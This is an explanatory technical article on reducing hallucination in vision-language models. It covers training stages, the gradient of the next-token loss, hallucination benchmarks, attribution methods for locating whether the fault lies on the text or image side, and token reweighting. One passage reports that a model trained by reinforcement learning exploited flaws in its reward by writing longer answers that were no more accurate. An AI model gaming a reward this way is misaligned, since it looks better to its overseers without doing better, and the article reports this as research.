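# Gradient analysis and regularisation terms for reducing hallucination when training multimodal language models

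## How vision-language models are trained and how hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text, and writes text in reply. Such models caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Sometimes they write text that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. The problem is older than the current models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, gave a captioning system a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, and the caption said she was sitting on a bench, though there was no bench in the picture. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors into three types: errors about the object itself, about an attribute of a real object (such as its colour or how many there are), and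 about the relation between two real objects.

Some research tries to reduce hallucination during training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Researchers use gradients to find out why a model underuses the image, and they change the loss or add terms to it so that the model uses the image more.

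### Encoder, projector and language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns an image $I$ into a list of vectors, roughly one per patch of the picture. A projector, usually a small network of one or two layers, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for its own words. The language model then reads the converted vectors alongside the text. In the notation of *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), with encoder $V_\psi$ and projector $P_\phi$, the language model receives

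$$e^{\text{img}} = P_\phi(V_\psi(I)),$$

a sequence of "visual tokens". (A token is a word or a piece of one.) LLaVA, an open model family that recurs throughout the work on hallucination, has this design. So does Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, two other models common in the older results, replace the simple projector with a module that queries the encoder's output through a fixed set of learned vectors.

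The projector can be much smaller than the models it connects. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a 50-million-parameter projector that joins a frozen 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, also frozen. This setup is experimental, but most current models update the encoder and language model together.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order of training, which starts from an existing encoder and language model. Developers first align the two on captioned images, usually freezing both (leaving their parameters unchanged) and training only the projector. They then use supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, to teach the model to reproduce given answers to questions about images, typically with every part trainable. Reinforcement learning may follow, commonly with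 GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. Many developers also use preference training, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked better, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Real recipes unfreeze the parts by degrees. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives this schedule for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Stage | Parts trained | Training tokens |
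|---|---|---|
| Projector warm-up | Projector | 300 billion |
| Vision-language alignment | Encoder, projector | 167 billion |
| Multimodal pre-training | All | 1.4 trillion |
| Long-context supervised fine-tuning | All | 550 billion |

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a quicker switch to full training. Only the projector is trained for the first 67 billion tokens, then all components are trained together, with text-only data mixed in to preserve the language model's skills.

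The choice of which parts to freeze affects hallucination, because a frozen part is not updated when the model makes mistakes. During alignment, the gradient passes from the language model's output back through the frozen language model to the projector, where it stops. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes the drawback that the encoder cannot adapt to the language objective. If the encoder blurs a small fork into the tablecloth, training on the text side cannot recover it. It is less clear whether unfreezing the encoder helps. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the published comparisons for text-generating models as mixed, although training the encoder greatly improved its own model, which outputs vectors for search rather than text.

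Some newer models have less distinct training stages because they use native multimodal pre-training, in which a single model learns from mixed images and text from the start. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that introduce visual data during base training. This approach may integrate vision and language more closely, but according to the ZAYA1 report it needs far more image-text data and can destabilise the language model early in training. Most methods for reducing hallucination have been tested on older modular models, especially LLaVA-1.5, so it is often unclear whether they also work on native multimodal models.

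In both designs, developers compute the loss only at text tokens, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) notes of native pre-training. *GroundAnything* (2026) also excludes the prompt for its image-text examples and counts only the tokens of the assistant's answer. The image therefore has no target of its own and can lower the loss only by improving the prediction of text tokens.

### The next-token loss and its gradient

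For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the next-token loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid I, \text{prompt}, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer so far. At each position the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $c$ is the correct token, the loss at that position is

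$$-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is exactly $p_i$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the correct token and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is now 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the right one.

Rohrbach and colleagues have an image that makes a good example: a plate of broccoli, which a captioning model described as having a fork beside it. A language model that saw only the preceding words ranked "fork", "spoon" and "bowl" highest for that position. Suppose a vision-language model gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the training caption has "spoon". (The probabilities and the spoon are invented.)

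| Word | $p$ | $y$ | $p - y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| spoon | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| bowl | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of "spoon" and lowers the other two, "fork" most. If training could move the logits directly by a full step, "spoon" would already lead with a probability of about 0.50, against 0.39 for "fork" and 0.10 for the third candidate.

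Now take a word that the text alone gives away. After "a group of people sitting around a dining", the model may put 0.95 on "table" without any help from the picture. If "table" is correct, the gradient on its logit is $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, one sixteenth the size of the gradient on "spoon". The other words share $+0.05$ between them. These numbers carry over to every parameter in the model through the chain rule. For the projector,

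$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \phi},$$

and the same holds for the encoder if it is trainable. When all the differences $p_i - y_i$ are close to zero, hardly any signal arrives at the parts that handle the image. The model has got the word right by its language prior, meaning what it would expect to say from the text alone, and looking at the table would gain it a further 0.05 at most.

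The argument has limits. It bounds only one factor of a product, and the other, $\partial z_i / \partial \phi$, might be large. It also describes a lack of pressure towards the image, not pressure away from it. And the language prior is sometimes wrong. If it puts 0.95 on "table" and the caption has "car", the gradient on "table" is $+0.95$, which is large. How much a model learns from its image thus depends on how often the training text differs from what the language prior predicts, which is not very often in ordinary captions.

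There is evidence that models rely on which things usually appear together. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a text-only language model would also make. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four newer models on COCO, a photograph collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. On average, 42 to 55 per cent of the objects that a model invented in an image were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In images with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. A strong language prior would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that weak gradients are the cause. Faulty training answers could also produce it, and Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models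 with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that LLaVA's training answers came from a text-only version of GPT-4 that never saw the images.

### Adding a term to the loss

A regularisation term is a quantity $R$ that researchers add to the main loss to favour some property of the model, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much it counts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda R, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{total}} = \nabla L + \lambda \nabla R.$$

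The gradients of the main loss $L$ and the regularisation term $R$ add, with the second scaled by a weight $\lambda$. If they point in similar directions, one step lowers both quantities. If the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, they conflict, and the weight determines whether both still improve. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $\nabla L = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla R = (-0.6, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the combined gradient is $(0.4, 0.8)$, and a small step against it lowers $L$ and $R$ equally, though $L$ falls at only 40 per cent of the speed it would have alone. $R$ rises at $\lambda = 0.5$, and $L$ rises at $\lambda = 2$. Only weights between 0.6 and about 1.67 lower both, and this range may change during training. Readers can't tell how wide the range was from a paper that reports a single value of $\lambda$.

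Sun and colleagues supply a working case. They trained a version of LLaVA by reinforcement learning to raise a reward $r$, which a second model had learned from human judgements of which answer hallucinated less. To this they added a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model in training, $\pi$, and the model at the outset, $\pi^{\text{INIT}}$:

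$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\, r - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{INIT}}) \,\right], \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

Here $\beta$ serves as $\lambda$. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. As the model drifts, the penalty pulls it back, even when this lowers the reward. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, but it did not fully succeed. Under the plain version of the reward, the model learned to write longer answers that were no more accurate, and the researchers had to give the reward model image captions to check against.

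### Three uses of gradients

The word "gradient" appears in papers on hallucination for quite different reasons, and it is easy to take one for another.

Some researchers use gradients to diagnose which inputs a trained model's answer depended on. They compute how the probability of a word such as "fork" changes with the image vectors or the words of the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. This measurement can be wrong. For instance, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, so it may mislead about what would happen if the image were removed.

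A gradient can also be part of the loss. Researchers may add a penalty on the size of a gradient, $R = \|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, so that training looks for settings at which small further changes would matter little. To minimise this, one needs the gradient of a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 = 2H\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That costs extra computation or calls for an approximation.

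The gradient usually appears only in the argument for a new loss. For example, a researcher might observe that predictable words leave a gradient of 0.05, conclude that training neglects the image, and give more weight to the words that depend on the image. The new loss contains probabilities and weights but no gradient term, and ordinary training minimises it. The gradient analysis is then a hypothesis about why the method should work. An improved score supports the method but does not confirm the hypothesis, because the change may have helped for another reason, such as making answers shorter.

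### What the benchmarks count

The oldest measure in regular use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues designed for captions. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto COCO's 80 categories ("player" becomes "person") and compares them with the objects that human annotators labelled in the image or named in their own captions. The measure has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

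Suppose a model writes "a man throws a frisbee to a dog, with a car and a bench behind them", but the image contains no bench. One of the five objects is hallucinated, so the per-object score is 0.2. The per-caption score is 1, because a caption counts as hallucinated if it contains any error. If a second caption names five objects, all real, the scores over the pair are 0.1 and 0.5, where lower is better for both.

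Current papers usually prompt models for long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail", with a limit of 512 tokens. Because a model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

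POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original test asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three of them about objects that are absent. It picks the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear together with those in the image ("adversarial"). InstructBLIP scored 89.3 in the random setting, 83.5 in the popular setting and 78.5 in the adversarial setting. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version with 27,000 questions across three image collections.

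The main metric for POPE is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the objects present that it confirms). A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 66.7 per cent, so papers also report the share of "yes" answers.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both formats on 1,004 newly annotated images. It scores descriptions on four metrics. CHAIR is the per-object error rate, here averaged over responses. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions, Hal is the share of responses with any hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of likely hallucinations for each image. If the frisbee picture had eight annotated objects and "bench" were on its list, the caption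 above would have a CHAIR of 0.2, a Cover of 0.5, a Hal of 1 and a Cog of 0.2. The yes/no questions test attributes and relations as well as existence.

AMBER computes F1 with "no" as the positive class, so its F1 is not comparable with POPE's. A model that always says "yes" has a recall of zero on AMBER. The early model mPLUG-Owl, which said "yes" to nearly everything, had an F1 between 66 and 69 on POPE and 18.9 on AMBER. The AMBER Score averages F1 with one minus CHAIR.

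*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answer changes when the picture does. It has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, of which 181 are edited versions of the others. One edit swaps Delaware and Arizona on a map; a model that still places Delaware furthest north is answering from memory. The benchmark reports accuracy over all questions (aAcc), the share of images for which the model gets every question right (fAcc), and the share of questions it gets right on every version of the image (qAcc). qAcc is by far the hardest of the three. In 2023, LLaVA-1.5 scored 46.9 per cent on aAcc and 10.6 per cent on qAcc, while random guessing scored 46.0 and 15.6 per cent.

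MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built, has 96 open questions of eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and absent objects. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and with a list of what the image contains, then rates it from 0 to 6. A rating below 3 means that the answer contains a hallucination; within each half of the scale, more informative answers score higher. Papers report the mean rating and the hallucination rate, and the mean can improve when the hallucination rate does not. Reinforcement learning made the answers of Sun and colleagues' larger model more informative but not more truthful. Its mean rating rose from 2.43 to 2.53, while its hallucination rate went from 0.55 to 0.57.

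*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests video models with 948 clips and 1,800 questions. Each test pairs a basic question with one that contains a false or unsupported detail. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so answering by coin flip would score 25 per cent on average. Three of the five categories cover content that contradicts the video: objects and relations, the order and length of events, and finer details. The other two cover content that the video cannot confirm, one for content that is true of the world and one for content that is not. To test the true kind, the researchers removed the last step from an instructional video and asked about it. The overall score is the average over the five categories. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses the same average, on 976 pairs.

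A wrong answer on any of these tests can have more than one cause. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on POPE questions altered in two ways. When they cropped the image to the object in question, many false denials became correct, so the models had failed to detect something small. When they kept the image unchanged and strengthened the suggestion in the text, many correct answers became wrong. POPE's score combines the two faults. HallusionBench partly separates them, using a decision tree to sort failures into "language hallucination" and "visual illusion", but it works from whole answers and cannot locate the fault inside the model.

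## Finding out whether the text or the image side is at fault

Suppose a model reports a fork beside a plate of broccoli when there is only bare tablecloth. The image encoder may have represented the tablecloth correctly, but the language model relied on its language prior instead. A loss term that makes answers depend more on the image should help in this case. Alternatively, the encoder may have represented the tablecloth as something like a fork, so the language model received bad information. The same loss term would then tie the answer more closely to a faulty signal, and the encoder or projector needs the training instead.

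A diagnosis therefore has to establish separately whether the information was available inside the model and whether the model used it. Input gradients provide evidence only about the second question.

### Estimating influence from gradients

In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much the image, the prompt and the answer so far each influence the next token. They call their method GACD.

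Let $z$ be the logit of a candidate next token. The inputs are image tokens $v_s$, prompt tokens $p_n$ and earlier output tokens $y_i$, each of them a vector. Close to the actual input, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the logit by a linear function:

$$z \approx \sum_s g^v_s \cdot v_s + \sum_n g^p_n \cdot p_n + \sum_i g^y_i \cdot y_i + \text{const}, \qquad g^v_s = \frac{\partial z}{\partial v_s},$$

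with $g^p_n$ and $g^y_i$ defined in the same way. A token's influence is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, and a group's influence is the total over its tokens:

$$I^v = \sum_s \|g^v_s\|_1, \qquad r^v = \frac{I^v}{I^v + I^p + I^y}.$$

The visual influence ratio $r^v$ is the image's share of the whole. Here is a miniature case with invented numbers, in which the model has written "broccoli" and is about to write "fork":

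| Input | Gradient of the "fork" logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| Image token 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Prompt token | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| Earlier output, "broccoli" | (0.7, −0.5) | 1.2 |

The image accounts for 0.4 of the total influence of 2.0, a ratio of 20 per cent. The word "broccoli" alone accounts for 60 per cent.

This number measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. The Taylor formula multiplies each gradient by the token's value, but the influence score leaves that value out. If image token 1 is the vector (1, 2), its term in the expansion is $0.2 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0$, although its influence is 0.3. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so evidence against the fork counts as much as evidence for it. A group's total also grows with its number of tokens, which favours an image split into hundreds of patches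 over a ten-word question.

Even so, on POPE's yes/no questions, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 all responded more to the prompt than to the image. Only InternVL2 responded more to the image, with a ratio above 50 per cent. In a longer description by mPLUG-Owl2, the ratio for objects fell as the answer went on, and the invented objects tended to appear where it was low.

GACD uses these estimates while the model is answering, not during training. It amplifies the image's effect on the logits until it matches the influence of the stronger text group. On adversarial POPE, this raised mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy from 72.5 to 84.2 per cent and left InternVL2's at 85.8. Wang, Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that models with a low ratio have the most to gain, but the pattern is loose, since LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest ratio and gained only 2.6 points.

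The researchers leave training to future work. To use the ratio as a training diagnostic, a developer would need access to the model's weights and a set of answers in which every object word is labelled real or invented. The developer would run each answer through the model, compute the ratio at each object word, and compare invented objects with real ones at similar positions, since the ratio drifts down as an answer gets longer anyway. The comparison has to stay within one model because the ratio's scale varies between models. GACD also stops long answers when the ratio drops below a threshold, and the thresholds that worked ranged from 2.5 per cent for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25 per cent for InstructBLIP. The diagnostic takes roughly one backward pass per word, which is practical for a sample. Turning the ratio into a loss term would take much more compute, because training would then need the gradient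 of a gradient.

### Where gradient estimates mislead

A gradient can vanish when the evidence is very strong, which is known as saturation. Suppose a model's score for "fork" is $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the total evidence from all patches that show a fork. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, yet removing the evidence would cut the score from 1 to 0. Saturation can therefore make the score seem independent of the image when the image evidence is strongest. Using logits avoids the flattening that softmax causes near a probability of 1, but saturation can still occur deeper in the network.

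Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the example the average is $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and multiplying by $x = 3$ gives the correct contribution of 1. When Wang, Shen and colleagues used it in place of the plain gradient on mPLUG-Owl2, accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.4 per cent and the time per question rose from 0.4 to 20 seconds. The plain gradient is therefore good enough for their remedy, although the comparison does not establish whether either method attributed the answers correctly.

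Fault is also hard to assign when the image and text interact. Let the score be $x \cdot q$, where $x = 1$ if the image shows a fork and $q = 1$ if the question asks about one. When both are 1, setting either to 0 takes the score from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole score. No split into an image share and a text share is correct here, and most questions about pictures have some of this structure.

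The image can also have a strong influence on a wrong answer. Wang, Shen and colleagues collected 100 COCO images with a chair but no table and 100 with a table but no chair. The model invented the missing object in 47 of them (23.5 per cent). In about 15 of those 47, the same image token had the most influence on both words, so that, for example, the patch showing the chair was also the strongest visual input to "table". A loss term that simply increased the image's influence might well make these answers worse.

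Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, avoid raw gradients. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$\Phi_j^{\ell} = \sum_i \frac{a_j W_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k W_{ki}}\, \Phi_i^{\ell+1},$$

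where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ and $W_{ji}$ its weight into unit $i$ of the next layer. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the shares add up to the score being explained. For LLaVA-1.5, image tokens received about 10 per cent of the relevance on a sample of 100 POPE questions.

They also checked whether this share affects the answers. At each step they adjusted the vectors through which the language model's attention reads its inputs, pushing relevance towards or away from chosen tokens and keeping everything else the same:

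| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| Towards random tokens | 83.4 |
| Towards all image tokens | 90.4 |
| Away from all image tokens | 82.7 |
| Towards the region showing the object | 92.1 |
| Away from that region | 79.8 |

This is better evidence than a correlation because the direction of the change and the choice of tokens both mattered. But every question in this test was about an object that was present, so "yes" was always right and any shift towards answering "yes" would look like better visual recognition. Such a shift cannot fully explain the results, because the method also raised average accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent on the full COCO version of POPE, where half the objects are absent. The method requires second-order derivatives at every step.

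### Evidence for a language-prior fault

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLaVA-1.5's image encoder alone could correctly answer the random-setting POPE questions that the full model had got wrong. The encoder, CLIP, has a matching text encoder, so they could measure how similar the vector for the image was to the vector for "A photo of a [object]". The image encoder answered 83.0 per cent of these questions correctly, with a precision of 83.7 per cent and a recall of 98.3 per cent. They concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucination comes mainly from the language model's priors.

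The figures support a narrower conclusion. POPE also counts denials of present objects as failures, and these scores imply that about 82 per cent of the failures were denials. A rule that always answered "yes" would have scored about 82 per cent, almost as much as the encoder. LLaVA's overall scores in the same paper make it possible to reconstruct rough counts for the 3,000 questions:

| LLaVA's error | Number | Encoder gave the right verdict |
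|---|---|---|
| Denied a present object | about 408 | about 401 |
| Invented an absent object | about 93 | about 15 |

When LLaVA invented an object, the encoder test usually made the same mistake. The result is decent evidence that LLaVA misses objects its encoder has detected, though the test gives positive answers so readily that it would confirm most present objects anyway. Most people use "hallucination" to mean inventing objects, and the result is no evidence that priors cause this. The test also used CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the vectors for individual patches.

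A probe gets closer to what the language model receives. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read object presence from a model's hidden states, using questions about both masked and unmasked objects. The classifiers were still 94.9 per cent accurate on image positions deep in the language model, while the model's own answers were 80.8 per cent accurate. The information was available, but the model failed to turn it into the right word. A classifier trained for one task can pick up signals that the model has never learned to use, though training could teach the model to use them.

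Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's output probabilities with and without the image. The KL divergence between the two was 1.20 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.46 on those it got wrong, so the image had less effect on the output when the model was wrong. A strong language prior would produce this result, but so would an uninformative image. If the encoder had failed to register a small fork, for example, the language model would have to rely mostly on the text.

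Their remedy provides a further check because it subtracts the text-only logits from the ordinary ones at answer time, which should help if priors are the problem. On COCO images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent in the random setting. But those models sampled their answers from the output probabilities, and subtracting logits also makes the choice less random. Wang, Shen and colleagues report 87.1 per cent for the unmodified model when it always picks its most probable token. In the adversarial setting, the subtraction reached 83.2 per cent, against 80.9 for the unmodified model. This leaves a gain of about two points that can be attributed to correcting the prior, and it appears where one would expect it, on objects that usually accompany what is in the picture.

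### Evidence for mixed causes

DO-Bench separates the two faults by varying the text and the image independently. Wang and colleagues generated 124 scenes, each containing an unusual object and missing an expected one that they had edited out. Each scene yields ten yes/no items. Eight keep the picture fixed and increase the pressure in the prompt over four steps. For the unusual object, the prompts range from a neutral question to one that opens "I am certain there is no…". For the missing object, they push towards a false "yes". The other two items keep the neutral question and crop the picture, first to the unusual object's immediate surroundings and then to the object itself.

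The benchmark condenses the answers into two scores:

$$\text{PerceptionAbility} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{FN}_{\text{surroundings}} + \text{FN}_{\text{object}}\right),$$

$$\text{PriorRobust} = 100\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)\right).$$

FN is the percentage of false denials in a cropped view. $A$ is the average rate of false denials as the pressure rises, and $B$ is the average rate of inventions, each computed as the area under its curve.

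| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

Most of these models could find the object in a close-up. They differed far more in whether they kept the answer under pressure. Larger models were not always more robust. InternVL2.5 scored 65.7 on PriorRobust with 8 billion parameters and 63.8 with 78 billion.

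Both scores need careful interpretation. A model that always answered "yes" would get 100 on PerceptionAbility, and InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 63 per cent of all items. PriorRobust measures whether a model accepts a claim in the prompt, not whether it relies on a prior learned from training text. A model could reject a user's mistaken claim and still assume that every dining table has chairs. Cropping is also ambiguous because it both enlarges the object for the encoder and removes the surroundings that made the object unexpected.

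The most useful result comes from testing four sizes of InternVL2.5 on every combination of pressure level and view of the unusual object. False denials fell with a closer view at every level of pressure, and rose with pressure in every view. The curves were roughly parallel for most sizes, so the two effects were roughly additive. A smaller test on 50 real photographs showed the same trends. Changing the encoder also matters. On LLaVA-1.5, *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) found a POPE accuracy of 82.2 per cent with a weaker encoder and 86.4 per cent with a stronger one.

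Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the fault inside the language model. They studied five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision, on adversarial POPE questions about absent objects. They ran each question normally, then again with enough noise on the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one component, such as the attention part of one layer, to its value from the normal run. The component's effect is

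$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects on right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues assigned those with a higher effect on right answers to a "grounding pathway", mostly in the middle and later layers. They assigned the rest to a "hallucination pathway", mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network. In every model, the grounding components had a positive average effect when the answer was right and a negative one when it was wrong. The researchers infer that visual evidence was present in the failures and that these components had come to carry the wrong answer.

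Much of this reversal follows from how the effect is defined. Restoring a component moves the model back towards its normal answer, which was wrong on these questions. The experiment also cannot rule out a fault on the image side, because the noise entered after the encoder and any encoder mistake was therefore already present in the normal run.

Their intervention is more informative. Scaling down the hallucination components cut invented objects by 40 to 76 per cent on 400 fresh questions and lowered accuracy by at most two points, while scaling down random components did not help. Some of the absolute changes are small. For LLaVA-v1.6 the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.0 per cent, which is at most eight answers. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error, so a model that invents fewer objects without becoming more accurate must be wrongly denying more objects that are present. Part of the effect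 may therefore be a general shift towards answering "no".

Without further tuning, the same intervention reduced relation errors on AMBER by 36 to 47 per cent in three of the five models. Attribute errors fell noticeably in only two, by 17 and 23 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features instead. They did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to diagnose each type of error separately.

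### From diagnosis to training change

A workable procedure needs a few hundred wrong answers and a similar number of right ones.

1. Check the training answers against their images. If the answers themselves describe absent objects, correct them before changing the loss.
2. Separate inventions from denials, and objects from attributes and relations.
3. Test availability. Train a linear probe on the vectors that leave the projector, test it on new images with both present and absent objects, and compare it with a rule that always says "yes".
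4. Test use. Set the image vectors to zero and leave everything else unchanged, as *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) does, then record how far the answer's probability moves. Gradients can then show which patches or words to inspect.
5. Repeat the wrong answers with a cropped image, and separately with a misleading claim in the prompt.

The match between result and remedy below is a starting guess, which a short training run should test before anyone commits to it.

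| Result | Likely fault | Kind of training change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds, and removing the image barely changes the answer | The language model ignores good information | Give more weight to words that depend on the image, or use preference training or rewards that favour such dependence |
| Probe fails, and a crop or a stronger encoder corrects the answer | The encoder or projector loses the information | Train those parts, with a loss term on the image representations |
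| Probe succeeds, and removing the image changes the answer a lot | The model draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees, as with the chair and table | Contrast the right object with the wrong one, or unlearn the specific association |
| A false claim in the prompt reverses a correct answer | The model defers to the text | Fine-tune on misleading or altered prompts |
| Cropping and neutral wording each correct some answers | Both sides contribute | Combine terms, adding one at a time and checking whether their gradients conflict |

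## Reweighting words and perturbing prompts in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers can change what a model learns from supervised fine-tuning without adding a separate penalty to the loss. They may multiply the loss at each token $t$ by a weight $m_t$, which scales the gradient on the logits there:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = m_t\,(p_i - y_i).$$

Giving a word a weight of 2 doubles its contribution to the gradient, and a weight of 0 removes that contribution. Changing the prompt leaves the gradient formula the same but changes the model's probabilities $p_i$, so a word that used to be easy to predict can produce a large gradient.

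### Favouring words that depend on the image

If predictable words give a model little reason to use the image, one remedy is to put more weight on the words that the image helps to predict. In *Seeing the Image*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran each training text through the model with and without its image and took the difference in each correct token's logit. They limited this difference to between 1 and 5, averaged it over neighbouring tokens and used the result as the token's weight. A word such as "truck" could therefore count up to five times as much as one such as "unique". *Decoupled Proxy Alignment* (2025) uses a similar weighting based on probabilities instead of logits.

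Xiao and colleagues also wanted to reduce the influence of faulty training text. Three annotators checked 100 captions from each of two widely used training sets, and about half the captions contained something that contradicted the picture. The image should make the contradictory words less likely, so the method gives them less weight. It mostly improved how well models read images. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-13B's score on questions about charts rose from 63.8 to 67.2. Xiao and colleagues found only comparable performance on POPE.

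Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, went further and removed some words from the loss altogether. They measured how much the image helps with each token by comparing the real image $I$ with a heavily blurred copy $\tilde I$:

$$g_t = \log p(y_t \mid I) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde I).$$

In LLaVA's training data, "standing" had a gain of 5.10, "white" 3.59 and "of" 0.01. Lee and Hwang averaged the gains over each answer and kept the 70 per cent of examples with the highest averages. They then computed the loss only at tokens whose gain was at least as high as the lowest average among these examples.

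| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object, ordinary training (%) | Selective training (%) | Reduction in tokens counted in the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.9 | 47.0 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.0 | 48.2 | 79 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 28.1 | 25.7 | 35 |
| Open-Qwen2VL-2B | 29.8 | 27.7 | 41 |

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on a random 70 per cent of the examples did not help, so the choice of examples and words mattered. It is less clear which mattered more, because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the same ablation. Selecting examples without selecting words brought the rate to 50.2 per cent in one and 52.1 per cent in the other.

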